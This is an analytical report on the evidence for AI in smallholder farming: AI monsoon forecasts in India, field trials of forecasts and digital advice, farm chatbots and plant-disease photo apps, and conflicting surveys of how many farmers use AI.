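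Aitken and colleagues graded the blend partly with the Brier score, which squares the gap between each probability and what happened (1 if onset came that week, 0 if it did not) and adds up the results, so a lower score is better. If the rains had arrived in the week after 26 June, the 42 per cent forecast would have added 0.34 to the score for that week and the 9 per cent forecast 0.83.

| Test | Blend's Brier score compared with the baseline |
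|---|---|
| One week ahead, 2000–2024, updated baseline | About 15% lower |
| One week ahead, 2000–2024, fixed historical dates | About 25% lower |
| All four weeks together, 2000–2024, fixed historical dates | 5–10% lower |
| All four weeks together, 2025, fixed historical dates | About 20% lower |

In the 2000–2024 tests, the blend still beat the updated baseline four weeks ahead, but only slightly. In 1965–1978, which the team held back from fitting the blend, the advantage was smaller and lasted three weeks. The 2025 result looks best mainly because the historical dates predicted poorly in an unusual year, while the blend was about as accurate as normal. So although the forecast looks "up to four weeks" ahead, most of what it adds to a farmer's own knowledge comes in the first week or two.

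### What a forecast is worth at planting time

Suppose that planting early gains a farmer 100 if the rain holds and loses 150 if a dry spell kills the seedlings, compared with waiting. If *p* is the chance of a dry spell, the expected gain from planting early is

*expected gain = 100(1 − p) − 150p = 100 − 250p*

This is positive when *p* is below 40 per cent, so the farmer should plant early below that level and wait above it. With a 30 per cent chance of a dry spell and no forecast, the farmer plants early and gains 25 on average. With a perfect forecast, the farmer would plant early only in the 70 per cent of years when the rain holds and gain 70 on average, so the forecast is worth 45.

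Real forecasts are imperfect, so they are worth less. The table adds two imperfect forecasts and a second farmer, who has no savings and would lose 300 in a dry spell, perhaps because they would have to borrow to buy new seed. That farmer should plant early only if the chance of a dry spell is below 25 per cent.

| Forecast | Average gain, farmer who would lose 150 | Average gain, farmer who would lose 300 |
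|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 |
| Gives a 25% or a 35% chance, equally often | 25 | 0 |
| Gives a 10% or a 50% chance, equally often | 37.5 | 30 |
| Perfect | 70 | 70 |

*Assumes that the forecast's percentages are accurate and that dry spells occur 30 per cent of the time.*

The first imperfect forecast is accurate but worth nothing, because it never changes either farmer's best choice. The second is worth more to the poorer farmer than to the other. Aitken and colleagues argue for sending probabilities because a plain instruction to plant or wait would give both farmers the same advice, even though a 30 per cent risk is acceptable to one and too high for the other.

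An overconfident forecast can harm farmers. If it gives a 20 per cent chance of a dry spell when the true chance is 45 per cent, the first farmer plants and loses 12.5 on average, whereas waiting would have cost nothing.

### The 2025 rollout

The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May 2025, eight days early, and the Indian press reported an early season. From 29 May its advance northwards stalled for more than two weeks. Both AI models had predicted the pause on 20 May, with heavy rain in the south in late May followed by almost three dry weeks across much of central India. The Innovation Commission says farmers received no other forecast of the pause. The Commission's secretariat is based at the University of Chicago's Development Innovation Lab, which also helped with the forecasts.

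The agriculture ministry sent the messages in five regional languages across parts of 13 states. Each forecast covered a two-degree square, about 200 kilometres across, so one message could go to villages whose rains began many days apart. In seven squares, lasting rain, as the researchers defined it, had begun before any forecast went out, and in five more a forecast went out one to three days after it began. Aitken and colleagues exclude these late forecasts from their 2025 results.

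The rollout cost about $0.027 a farmer, or roughly $1 million in total, including making the forecasts and testing the wording of the messages. Michael Kremer, a Nobel prize-winning economist who helped lead the project, estimates that it probably earned farmers more than $100 for every dollar spent. For that to be true, farmers would need to have gained an average of just over $2.70 each. If only one in ten acted on the message, each of them would need to have gained just over $27. That is plausible, but the estimate is not based on measured incomes in the rollout.

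Surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar found that 31 to 52 per cent of farmers had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), a government document. Most had changed when they prepared the land or sowed, or which crops and inputs they used. The farmers reported these changes themselves to government call centres, so some may have given the answer they thought the caller wanted. There was also no comparison group, and with no rain for weeks, many farmers would have delayed sowing anyway.

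### What the Odisha comparison can show

A better test took place in the eastern state of Odisha. The non-profit Precision Development (PxD), which helped design the messages, describes it in *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. Blocks, which are subdivisions of districts, were randomly assigned so that farmers in 57 blocks got recorded voice calls and texts, while farmers in 61 got only texts. Interviewers then surveyed 1,007 farmers in the first group and 1,051 in the second about whether they remembered and understood the forecast, what they planted and how the crop did.

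The difference between the groups measures what the calls add, which is useful because some farmers cannot read a text and calls cost more. It does not measure the effect of the forecast itself, because both groups received it. If both groups planted the same way, the texts might have been enough on their own, or farmers might have ignored the texts and calls alike. If the farmers who got calls planted differently, that would be good evidence that the forecast changes decisions.

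With about 1,000 farmers in each group, the survey could probably detect a gap of 6 to 9 percentage points in the share who changed their planting. A difference of a few per cent in yield would be much harder to detect. PxD's registry lists the study as completed but has no results for it.

### The Telangana trial

The strongest evidence that a monsoon forecast changes planting comes from a trial of about 1,240 households in 250 villages in Telangana, southern India. The trial, described in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 100 villages to receive a forecast, 50 to receive an offer of insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to receive neither. The World Bank was among the funders.

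The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, which used a statistical method, not AI, to find "tipping points" in climate data from the months before the monsoon. Farmers received it about 40 days before the rains. In 37 of the previous 50 years, the method would have predicted their arrival to within a week. Fieldworkers delivered the forecast in person, along with a record of its past accuracy, and worked with a crop research institute that local farmers already trusted.

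That year's forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon, so its effect depended on what each farmer had expected. An earlier version of the paper, *The value of forecasts* (2025), gives the fullest results.

| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Spending on the farm | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon (a good season) | −22% | −10%* | −$400* |
| Average monsoon | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
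| Late monsoon (a poor season) | +21%* | +31% | −$65* |

*Compared with farmers who had the same expectations in villages without a forecast. An asterisk marks a difference that would appear by chance more than one time in 20 if the forecast had no effect.*

The Innovation Commission puts the rise in spending at 34 per cent. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon were also about a third more likely to plant cash crops such as cotton, which loses more yield than rice when the rains come late. As the theory predicts, farmers who had been too optimistic cut back and those who had been too pessimistic expanded. These responses roughly cancel out, so a forecast like this one should change total planting very little on average. Insurance, by contrast, led the optimistic farmers to invest more.

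The effect on profits is less clear. Floods hit more than half of the farmers in July, and those who had planted more valuable crops lost more. Among farmers who escaped the floods, profits rose by about $493 for those who had expected a late monsoon and fell by $341 for those who had expected an early one, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*. Both estimates are imprecise, and the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance. Farmers who planted less seemed to earn more from other businesses, but only by about $80, which could be due to chance. The trial does not show that these farmers were better off financially that season.

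Households in the forecast villages consumed 7 per cent more food per person than households in the comparison villages, where J-PAL puts the average at $13.22 a person over 30 days. The gain is a little under a dollar a person each month. If the forecasts had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time, and food was one of several measures, which makes a chance result more likely. Spending on other goods and livestock did not change, and the estimated increases in assets and savings were too uncertain to rely on.

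Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's profits are a poor test of a forecast. In the planting example, a farmer who hears of a 50 per cent chance of a dry spell should wait, yet half the time the rain holds and a neighbour who planted earns 100 more. They propose testing whether farmers change their decisions instead, since people who understand a forecast act on it only if they expect to benefit. This is a good test of whether a forecast is useful, but only if farmers understand it. It also cannot show how much they gain, which a government needs to know when deciding what to spend.

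The Telangana results should carry over to AI forecasts to some extent, because farmers respond to a forecast's content, whatever method produced it. But India's rollout of AI forecasts sent texts with less warning, covered larger areas and gave probabilities instead of a single range of dates, so its effect on each recipient is probably smaller than in the Telangana trial. It reached about 75,000 times as many people.

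### Other trials and one null result

The Innovation Commission reviewed six randomised trials of weather forecasts and found that farmers changed their behaviour in five of them. In Pakistan, farmers used less pesticide and irrigated less when heavy rain was forecast. Four trials that measured financial effects found gains of $5 to $141 a farmer. In the Colombian trial, forecasts cut labour costs by about $103, but that estimate is imprecise. In another trial, in Odisha, weather-based farm advice raised profits by $4.50 to $13 on average, and by $30 to $47 in areas with too much rain.

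A trial in the Indian state of Maharashtra was the exception. Farmers there received up to a hundred texts a month that mixed weather with market prices and crop advice. The farmers changed nothing, perhaps because the forecasts were hard to notice among the other messages. The 2025 rollout avoided this problem by sending a few messages on one subject.

Burlig and colleagues cite research by Rosenzweig and Udry, who found that the Indian weather service's forecast of total monsoon rainfall was unrelated to actual rainfall in much of the country. Farmers in areas where the forecast had been accurate invested more after a favourable one. Farmers seem to learn which forecasts to trust, so sending them poor ones could make them ignore good ones later.

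### Why governments give forecasts away

Economists call a forecast a public good because one farmer's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and it is hard to stop people sharing it. In Pakistan, farmers who received no forecasts also adjusted their work when more of their neighbours received them. According to IGC, Telangana farmers valued the monsoon forecast as highly as insurance that would pay about 20 per cent of average crop revenue in a late monsoon. But a company that sold the forecast to one farmer in a village might find that the others already knew it.

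The costs also favour free provision, because most of them don't rise with the number of farmers served. Sending the 2025 messages cost less than half a cent a farmer, or under $190,000 in total. The rest of the $1 million, more than $800,000, went on work that costs the same for one farmer or a hundred million. If the service reached all of the more than 100 million numbers in the government's register, it would cost about 1.3 cents a farmer. Milking robots, by contrast, don't get cheaper for each farmer as more farmers buy them.

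A ministry that gives forecasts away has no sales to judge them by, so it can keep sending texts that nobody reads. Surveys and trials therefore matter more for free forecasts than for machines that farmers buy.

### The World Bank's $560 and the 2026 season

In August 2026 the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) said that "an AI weather forecasting system" in Telangana had led some smallholders to raise farm spending by up to a third and brought others net savings of up to $560 each. Telangana Today's *AI-powered weather forecasts help small farmers in Telangana save USD 560 each* (2026) says the evidence came from a 2025 study in Medak and Mahbubnagar, the two districts where Burlig and colleagues worked. The rise in spending also matches their result, so the World Bank was describing a trial of a forecast that did not use AI.

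The $560 is also weak evidence of a gain. Burlig and colleagues list "net savings" as a measure of household welfare, alongside assets, and call the estimate imprecise. If the $560 comes from that measure, it is money that households had put aside, not costs they had avoided. The Deccan Chronicle reported that some farmers had cut costs by up to a third when the forecast was favourable, but in the trial, farmers who received a favourable forecast spent more.

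The 2026 season was a harder test for AI forecasts because forecasters expected El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that often weakens the Indian monsoon. The 2025 system had little direct information about the ocean. AIFS does not use sea temperatures, and the team ran NeuralGCM with seasonal averages. The blend also uses historical dates without adjusting for El Niño years. The models still start from the current state of the atmosphere, which El Niño will already have affected, so leaving out ocean data may reduce accuracy only slightly in the first week or two. It could matter more at four weeks, when the blend's advantage is already small.

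By August 2026, AI-based monsoon and weather advisories had reached about 52.8 million Indian farmers, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026). That month Ramnath Thakur, a junior agriculture minister, told parliament that the government had not specifically assessed AI's effect on farming. The monsoon forecasts rate as "sold to some farms" on the readiness scale, although they reach far more people than any machine with that rating. The government has kept sending them, but nobody has shown how many farmers use them from one season to the next or how much they gain.

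## Do advice chatbots and disease-recognition apps help small farmers?

Advice by phone can help smallholders a little. The best evidence comes from recorded voice messages in the Indian state of Odisha, where farmers who received them harvested about 4 per cent more rice than those who did not. Chatbots could help more because they answer a farmer's own question at once, but the main randomised trials of farm chatbots had no published results by December 2026. Apps that diagnose crop disease from a photo have a longer record. In a test on cassava, one app recognised disease better than farmers and extension officers, the advisers whom governments and charities send to farms.

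Advice chatbots and disease-recognition apps are meant to make up for a shortage of agricultural extension officers. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, puts the ratio at about one officer for every 1,150 farmers in India and one for every 5,000 in Kenya.

### How a farm chatbot answers a question

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five chatbots that teams built for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar with money from the Gates Foundation. In its example, the rains are late, so a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, calls an advisory service and asks in Swahili when to plant.

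A speech-recognition network turns her words into Swahili text, and a translation network turns the text into English. The software identifies the question as being about beans and the weather, and fetches a forecast from an outside supplier. It searches a library of farm manuals and guidelines that the team has checked, and finds planting advice for beans in Kenya. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, writes an answer from the question, the forecast and the planting advice. Translation software turns the answer into Swahili, and a speech network reads it out. The farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she asked.

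The search of the library, known as retrieval, is the main safeguard against bad advice. Software commonly does it by turning every passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question and compares the lists:

*similarity = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …) ÷ (length of q × length of d)*

Here *q* is the question's list, *d* is a passage's list, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.8, 0.6), a passage on planting beans at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and a passage on storing maize at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. The language model receives only the bean passage.

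Retrieval gives the team some control, because deleting an outdated manual stops the search from finding it. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong passage, or if the model misstates the right one or adds something that no passage contains.

### Slow replies, missing languages and the library

A mistake in speech recognition or translation carries into every later step. Speech software transcribed one Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" as the word for mosquitoes, which led to a search on the wrong subject. Translation software read some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy as "money". These common farm words are rare in the general text and speech used to train such software.

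Advice chatbots work fairly well in English, Hindi and Swahili. Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar are much harder, because there are fewer recordings and texts to train on and people spell the same word in different ways. The chatbots are therefore weakest for farmers who speak only a local language, many of whom also cannot read. Devex's *The AI apps helping the world's low-income farmers work smarter* describes a chatbot in Malawi called Ulangizi that draws on the government's farm manual and answers in Chichewa, while a local agent reads the replies aloud to farmers.

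Voice replies are also slow. Each question passes through at least four networks, and the recording may first have to travel to a computer in another country. All five teams struggled to keep the delay below five seconds. One cut its average delay from about four minutes to just under ten seconds by using computers inside the country and sending smaller audio files.

Building the library of sources takes the most patience. Most teams collected dozens of sources, and some more than 100, mostly in English. Qualified staff had to check them for errors and outdated advice, negotiate access to private sources, and keep checking as recommendations changed. Collis and colleagues say that the teams duplicated much of this work.

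People also have to check the chatbots' answers. Digital Green, the non-profit behind FarmerChat, one of the five chatbots, tests it on set questions with model answers and reviews 15 per cent of its usage logs by hand, according to O'Reilly's *Generative AI for Farming*. This can catch a recurring mistake, but only after some farmers have heard it. In a Ghanaian system, an extension officer checks the chatbot's draft instead. In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), 36 farmers strongly agreed that this made them trust the advice more. But extension officers are scarce, and checking every answer takes their time. If each of a Kenyan officer's 5,000 farmers asked one question a week and each answer took two minutes to check, the officer would need about 167 hours a week.

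### Diagnosing a sick plant from a photo

Farmers often use chatbots to find out what is wrong with a plant. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* lists pest and disease diagnosis, often with photos, among the main uses of FarmerChat. With specialised apps that only diagnose, the farmer photographs a leaf, and a network trained on labelled pictures returns the most probable disease.

The idea of diagnosing crop diseases from photos took off in 2016, when Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé published *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*. They trained a network on the PlantVillage collection, which then held 54,306 photos covering 14 crops and 26 diseases. On PlantVillage photos held back from training, it named the crop and its disease correctly 99.35 per cent of the time. On photos from other sources, its accuracy fell to about 31 per cent. Random guessing among the 38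 possible answers would have scored 2.6 per cent, so the network had learned something about disease, but it would usually have given a farmer the wrong diagnosis.

Part of the 99 per cent accuracy came from cues other than the leaves. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, trained a program on just eight background pixels from each picture, and it was right 49 per cent of the time. This is probably because photographers took the pictures of each disease in batches, so the light and backdrop differed between diseases. Pictures taken in a field lack that clue. They also include soil, shadows and other leaves, and the plant may have two diseases at once, or a shortage of nitrogen that looks like disease. Later methods have narrowed the gap in accuracy between PlantVillage photos and realistic ones but have not closed it.

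To be useful, an app only has to do better than the advice a farmer would otherwise get. In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Mrisho and colleagues (2020) compared the Nuru app with extension officers and farmers in East Africa at identifying two viral diseases of cassava and mite damage. Nuru is free, works offline and was developed by Penn State University and its partners. Some of its developers were on the research team. Nuru was right 65 per cent of the time, officers 40 to 58 per cent and farmers 18 to 31 per cent.

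Checking six leaves on each plant instead of one raised Nuru's accuracy to between 74 and 88 per cent. Disease does not show equally on every leaf, so a single photo can miss it. Suppose an app detects the disease on 30 per cent of an infected plant's leaves and calls the plant sick if any leaf tests positive. If the results for different leaves are independent, checking six leaves will identify 88 per cent of infected plants (1 − 0.7⁶). The same rule also increases false alarms. An app that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy leaves would call 26 per cent of healthy plants sick, and the farmer might pull them up or buy a spray unnecessarily.

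The Nuru test covered three well-known problems on one crop, and networks have improved since 2020. The test is weak evidence about apps such as Plantix, which cover many crops, because a network has more diseases to confuse with one another as more are added. Farmers also need to be able to act on a correct diagnosis. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats maize, but recommends a spray she cannot afford.

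### The Odisha trial

Odisha's service, Ama Krushi, is simpler than a chatbot. Precision Development, the non-profit that helped word India's monsoon texts, built it with the state government, which took it over in 2022. Farmers get a free recorded message each week, suited to their land and sowing method. Agronomists time the advice to the weather, and when many farmers report the same pest, everyone in the area hears how to deal with it. Farmers can also record a question and get a recorded answer, usually within two days.

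Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, recruited 13,675 rice farmers in five districts and randomly assigned half of them to the service. Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development and a third sits on its board. The main results come from a smaller sample, because the team surveyed only the first 5,204 farmers afterwards, and about 80 per cent of them answered at least once. The profit figures come from 1,929 farmers in a single season.

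| Outcome | Farmers with the service, compared with the rest | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rice harvest, two seasons | 4.1% larger | Good |
| Losing more than half the crop, second season | 9.6% less likely | Good |
| Rice profit, first season | $4.50 to $13 higher | Weak: could be zero |
| Rice profit in areas with excessive rain, first season | $30 to $47 higher | Suggestive |
| Harvest in areas hit by river flooding, second season | No difference | Weak: few farmers affected |

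The profit figures come from the Innovation Commission's review. Precision Development's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025) gives $26 to $39 for the rainy areas. Much of the range comes from the price used to value the rice. The farmers sold about a third of their harvest and probably ate most of the rest, which would have sold to a trader for 14 rupees a kilogram but cost 29 rupees in a shop.

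The average gain is very uncertain, and the data on the researchers' main measure are consistent with anything from a loss of about $20 to a gain of $29. The result for the rainy areas is stronger and easier to explain. Heavy rain submerged fields there in 2021, and farmers without the service made almost no profit from rice. Farmers with the service had heard which seeds survive flooding and when to reapply fertiliser afterwards, and they harvested 9.4 per cent more. After correcting for the number of comparisons the team made, the harvest gain is barely statistically significant and the profit gain is not significant.

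The team also used satellite images to estimate yields for almost every farmer in the trial, including those it never surveyed. These estimates showed a smaller gain, about 0.5 per cent in the first season and none in the second. They were typically wrong by more than a third of the average yield and tend to understate real differences, so they do not overturn the survey results. They are still a reason to treat the 4 per cent as the optimistic end of the range.

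Farmers picked up 55 per cent of the service's calls in the first season and 40 per cent in the second. Only 4 per cent of farmers recorded a question in the first season and 1 per cent in the second, so nearly all the benefit must have come from messages they had not asked for. A chatbot that only answers questions would have missed most of these farmers, unless quick answers made them far more willing to ask.

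### Why a few dollars can be enough

Ama Krushi's budget stayed at about $1 million a year while its users grew from 1.4 million in 2021 to 5.5 million in 2023. The cost therefore fell from about $0.71 a farmer to $0.19. Cole and colleagues estimate the long-run benefit by assuming that the messages help only farmers hit by excessive rain, about 6 per cent of them in a typical year:

*benefit per farmer = 0.06 × $30 = $1.80*

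That is about nine times the cost. If the true gain were only $3.20 for each affected farmer, a tenth of the estimate, the service would still roughly break even. Using the 2021 share of farmers who had such rain, 21 per cent, would have made the result look much better, so the ten-year average is fairer. The weak point is that the $30 comes from one season in five of the state's thirty districts.

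Services like these have had similar results elsewhere. A 2025 review by Beach and colleagues found that digital advice raised farmers' incomes by 6 per cent on average, although half of its ten income studies found no clear change (reported in Vota, 2026, *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?*).

Chatbots cost more. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* puts the cost of AI advice at about $1.50 a farmer a year, mostly for signing farmers up and getting them to use it. A benefit of $1.80 exceeds that by only about $0.30. A chatbot therefore has to help farmers considerably more than Ama Krushi did, or sign them up far more cheaply, to be as good a use of public money.

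Farmers are unlikely to cover the cost of tailored advice themselves. *Try before you buy*, an experiment in Nigeria, found that they would pay about $1 to $2 a year for it. Using the advice for two years raised that amount by 19 to 85 per cent, but it still did not cover the cost of delivery. Governments and donors will have to decide whether to pay, and to do that they need to know how chatbots affect the farmers who get them.

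### Three trials, no results yet

Researchers have registered three large trials, in Kenya (Abate et al., 2025, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*), Ethiopia (Abate et al., 2026, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI*) and Nigeria (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*).

| Country | Size | Who gets what | What it measures | Ends |
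|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 600 villages, 3,000 farmers | Half the villages get FarmerChat; half of each group also see a motivational video | Use of advice, farming practices, output, income, nutrition | March 2027 |
| Ethiopia | 317 villages, 2,600 farmers | Officers learn FarmerChat in two-thirds of the villages; in half of those they also sign farmers up | Knowledge, practices, output, food consumption | January 2028 |
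| Nigeria | 240 villages, 1,680 maize-growing households | Every village gets a chatbot; three-quarters also get advice about risk | Fertiliser use, trust, yield, profit | December 2027 |

The Kenyan trial is the most direct test. Staff install FarmerChat on farmers' phones and show them how to ask a good question, and researchers compare their villages with others over two seasons. The comparison counts every farmer who got the app, including those who never open it. If a third of farmers use it and gain 9 per cent, the measured effect will be 3 per cent. That figure suits a government deciding whether to hand out the app, but it understates the effect on farmers who use it. Researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) lead the trial, and the institute is also helping Digital Green to improve FarmerChat. Registering the outcomes in advance makes it harder for the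 researchers to report only the favourable ones.

The Ethiopian trial will separate the effect of training officers from that of putting the app in farmers' hands, but it is too small to reliably detect modest gains in farm revenue. The researchers calculate that they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise only if it is about 21 per cent or more. The harvest gain in Odisha was 4 per cent. Detecting a rise that small would take more than 8,000 villages, because the sample a trial needs grows with the square of the precision. If the Ethiopian trial finds no clear change in revenue, that will not show that the chatbot fails. The trial has a better chance of detecting changes in farming practices, such as planting in rows.

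In Nigeria, Chamberlin and colleagues are testing whether farmers invest differently when they understand the risk, which India's monsoon forecasts also tried to convey. The comparison group uses a chatbot that gives a single estimate of what fertiliser will return. The other groups learn how much the return could vary with rain and prices, and some also watch a video or play an investment game with real payoffs. Because every group gets a chatbot, the study cannot show whether having one is better than having none.

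J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a smaller pilot in Kenya, due to end in January 2027, of a WhatsApp chatbot that also links farmers with local suppliers. The full trial would include a group that gets only the advice, which could show whether advice or access to supplies helps farmers more.

### Happy users and large counts

Until those results arrive, most of the evidence consists of surveys and usage figures. The most careful survey is *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, for which the survey company 60 Decibels worked with Digital Green to interview 450 Kenyan users of FarmerChat. Of these users, 99 per cent thought the advice trustworthy. Interviewers reminded farmers of their recent questions but not the answers, then asked what they had done next. Two-thirds had acted, and four-fifths of those described actions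 that at least partly matched the chatbot's advice. This is good evidence that about half the users remember the advice and follow it.

These results don't show that the farmers were better off, because there was no comparison group and some farmers would have done the same after asking a neighbour. Users are also not typical smallholders. In an earlier 60 Decibels survey of more than 800 farmers using the chatbots that Collis and colleagues describe, 30 per cent had a degree or other higher qualification. The 99 per cent trust figure is reassuring only if the advice is nearly always right, because farmers who trust everything will not catch the mistakes.

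Farmers also cannot easily judge the benefit themselves. In Odisha, the average profit from rice before the trial was $137, with a standard deviation of about $290 between farmers. Nobody could notice a gain of $4.50 against differences that large. The same problem affects the Ghanaian survey, in which most of the 36 farmers estimated that the system had saved most of their crop.

Query counts are even less useful to a funder. The World Bank cites 8.2 million questions to the Indian government's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot, but these were about subsidy payments, not farming. IFPRI's *Grounding AI in practice* reports that FarmerChat answered over 200 million queries from 165,000 farmers in a year. That is more than 1,200 per farmer, or over three a day, and is probably a mistake. The World Bank also reports that a chatbot called Virtual Agronomist raised profits by "up to 4.7 times", without saying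 what it compared. A good season may explain as much of that best-case result as the advice does.

Chatbots are therefore "in field trials" on the readiness scale, even though Digital Green counts more than a million FarmerChat users. They work outdoors and farmers like them, but donors pay for most of them and nobody has measured how much they add to harvests. Photo-diagnosis apps have the same rating. Nuru has beaten the usual advice on one crop, in a test its developers took part in, and the apps that cover many crops still need the same kind of test, run independently. Ama Krushi, which does not use deep learning, has gone further than either, since 84 per cent of its farmers were still listening in the second season and the state now runs it. Drawing on that experience, its builder, Precision Development, is now making PaddyAI, an assistant that helps agronomists prepare more specific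 advice for each farmer, and has chosen not to make it a chatbot.

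## How many farmers use these tools?

In a 2026 survey covering ten countries, about one farmer in six used generative AI for farm tasks, and most of them did not pay for it. Robots were among the least used technologies. Most large American crop farms use automatic steering and digital maps, but those tools are older and mostly work without deep learning. The US Department of Agriculture does not count deep learning separately, so estimates of AI use come largely from private firms and range from 14 to 75 per cent.

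### McKinsey's ten countries

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 5,500 farmers between April and July 2026 for its *Global Farmer Insights* (2026). Seventeen per cent used generative AI for farm tasks, and 4 per cent paid for it, though some of those may have paid for a general subscription unrelated to farming. Use was highest in Latin America and North America. Half of the farmers used at least one farm technology.

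McKinsey notes that generative AI is easier to adopt than technology that needs new equipment. Its use in the United States is growing about as fast as that of the most quickly adopted farm technologies. But only 6 per cent of farmers named AI tools or AI search as a trusted source for decisions, while 56 per cent named agronomists as a top influence on what they buy.

*Farmers Are Embracing AI More Than Any Other Tech, McKinsey Says* (Hirtzer, 2026), Bloomberg's report on the survey, gave the 17 per cent as a share of "the world's farmers". A survey of ten countries cannot support that claim. If McKinsey questioned similar numbers of farmers in each country, India's farmers count for no more than Canada's, although India has far more of them. FarmerChat has more than a million users, but India alone has more than 100 million farmers. Many smallholders may use ChatGPT instead, but the worldwide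 share is probably well below 17 per cent.

### Fourteen per cent or seventy-five?

Two American firms published very different figures in 2026 for farmers' use of AI tools. Bushel (2026), which sells farm software, surveyed about 1,400 farmers in the United States and Canada, and 14 per cent said they were currently using AI tools on their farm. MorganMyers, a marketing agency for farm and food companies, announced that 75 per cent of farmers and ranchers had used AI tools such as ChatGPT to support their operations, according to Agri Marketing's *MorganMyers Survey*.

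Chance cannot explain a gap of 61 percentage points. MorganMyers surveyed only 166 producers, but random error in a sample that size would rarely move a figure of 75 per cent by more than about 7 points.

The wording of the questions explains much of the difference. A farmer who once asked ChatGPT to draft a letter to a landlord has "used" AI, but might well answer no when asked about using it on the farm today. Bushel's phrase also brings to mind fields and machines, while farmers do much of their AI work at a desk. Among the larger farms in its survey that used AI, 50 per cent used it for business or financial analysis and 25 per cent for predicting yields or for agronomy. The pattern was similar in MorganMyers's survey, where 49 per cent of farmers used AI mainly for personal research and drafting, 40 per cent for crop planning or planting decisions, and over 30 per cent for livestock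 nutrition or business management.

Farmers also differ over what counts as AI. In AgWeb's *Farm Business In 2026*, Bushel's Julia Eberhart suggests that the 11 per cent who were unsure whether they used it may have been thinking of software with AI built in. A 2025 study by the seed and chemical company Syngenta found that most farmers saw agricultural AI as "distant and alien" but were comfortable with the term "digital farming". Mentioning ChatGPT by name, as MorganMyers did, probably helps farmers remember using AI. A grower whose sprayer uses a neural network to find weeds might still answer no to Bushel or MorganMyers.

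The two firms also surveyed different people. Bushel's software serves grain buyers and the farmers who sell to them, so its respondents were probably mostly grain growers. In MorganMyers's survey, row-crop producers were among the lightest users of AI, while dairy farmers, farmers under 35 and large operations were the heaviest. This difference in respondents explains only part of the gap, because 45 per cent of MorganMyers's row-crop farmers still reported more than low use.

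Small surveys can also attract people who already like technology. In the academic survey *Farmer Perspectives on Digital Agriculture in the US Midwest*, 93 per cent of the 247 respondents used digital farm technology. In the government's much larger 2025 sample, 42 per cent of farms in Iowa used precision agriculture, as did 50 per cent in North Dakota, which had the highest share of any state. The definitions differ, but not enough to explain so wide a gap.

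Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. MorganMyers concluded that companies selling AI to farmers must earn their trust, which is the kind of work it does for clients. Bushel is a software company and would gain more from a high figure than a low one, which makes its 14 per cent more believable. Even if every unsure farmer in its survey was a user, the share would be only 25 per cent. A figure between 14 and 25 per cent is also consistent with McKinsey's survey, in which North America was above the average of 17 per cent.

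| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 5,500 farmers in ten countries | Uses generative AI for farm tasks | 17% (4% pay) |
| Bushel | About 1,400 farmers in the US and Canada | Uses AI tools on the farm today | 14% (11% unsure) |
| MorganMyers | 166 US producers | Has ever used AI tools to support the operation | 75% |

In a survey by Purdue University and the exchange operator CME Group, 52 per cent of 400 farmers saw no meaningful benefit at present from AI and data-driven tools (Fertilizer Daily, 2026). Those farmers all produce at least $500,000 worth of goods a year (Farm Policy News, *Many Producers Fighting for Survival in 2026, Survey Shows*, 2026). They are the farmers most likely to own such tools, so the share who see no benefit is probably higher among American farmers as a whole. The other 48 per cent do not all use AI, because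 the question also covered ordinary data tools.

### Does half of everyone use AI weekly, or half of the users?

News reports differ on a second MorganMyers figure, the share of producers who use AI tools at least weekly. The agency's release said that 75 per cent had used AI tools and that nearly half "of that group" used them weekly or more, which would be about 36 per cent of all producers (0.75 × 0.48). Zimmerman (2026), in *MorganMyers Surveys AI Use on the Farm*, repeated the release's wording. But Kiowa County Press' *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* gives the figure as 48 per cent of all respondents, and Iowa Farm Bureau's *Artificial intelligence gaining ground in ag* (2026) also refers to nearly half of farmers.

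The phrase "of that group" looks like a slip in the release, because the survey's other results fit better with 48 per cent of everyone. MorganMyers classed 64 per cent of dairy producers as active users, and 45 per cent of row-crop farmers reported more than low use. If the overall figure were 36 per cent, dairy and row-crop farmers would both be above average, and the remaining producers would have to be far below it. MorganMyers also found that farmers use general chatbots more than the AI built into farm software, which 39 per cent use at least weekly. That order would be reversed if only 36 per cent used chatbots. Neither argument is conclusive, since "active" may not mean weekly and the 39 per cent may also leave some farmers out.

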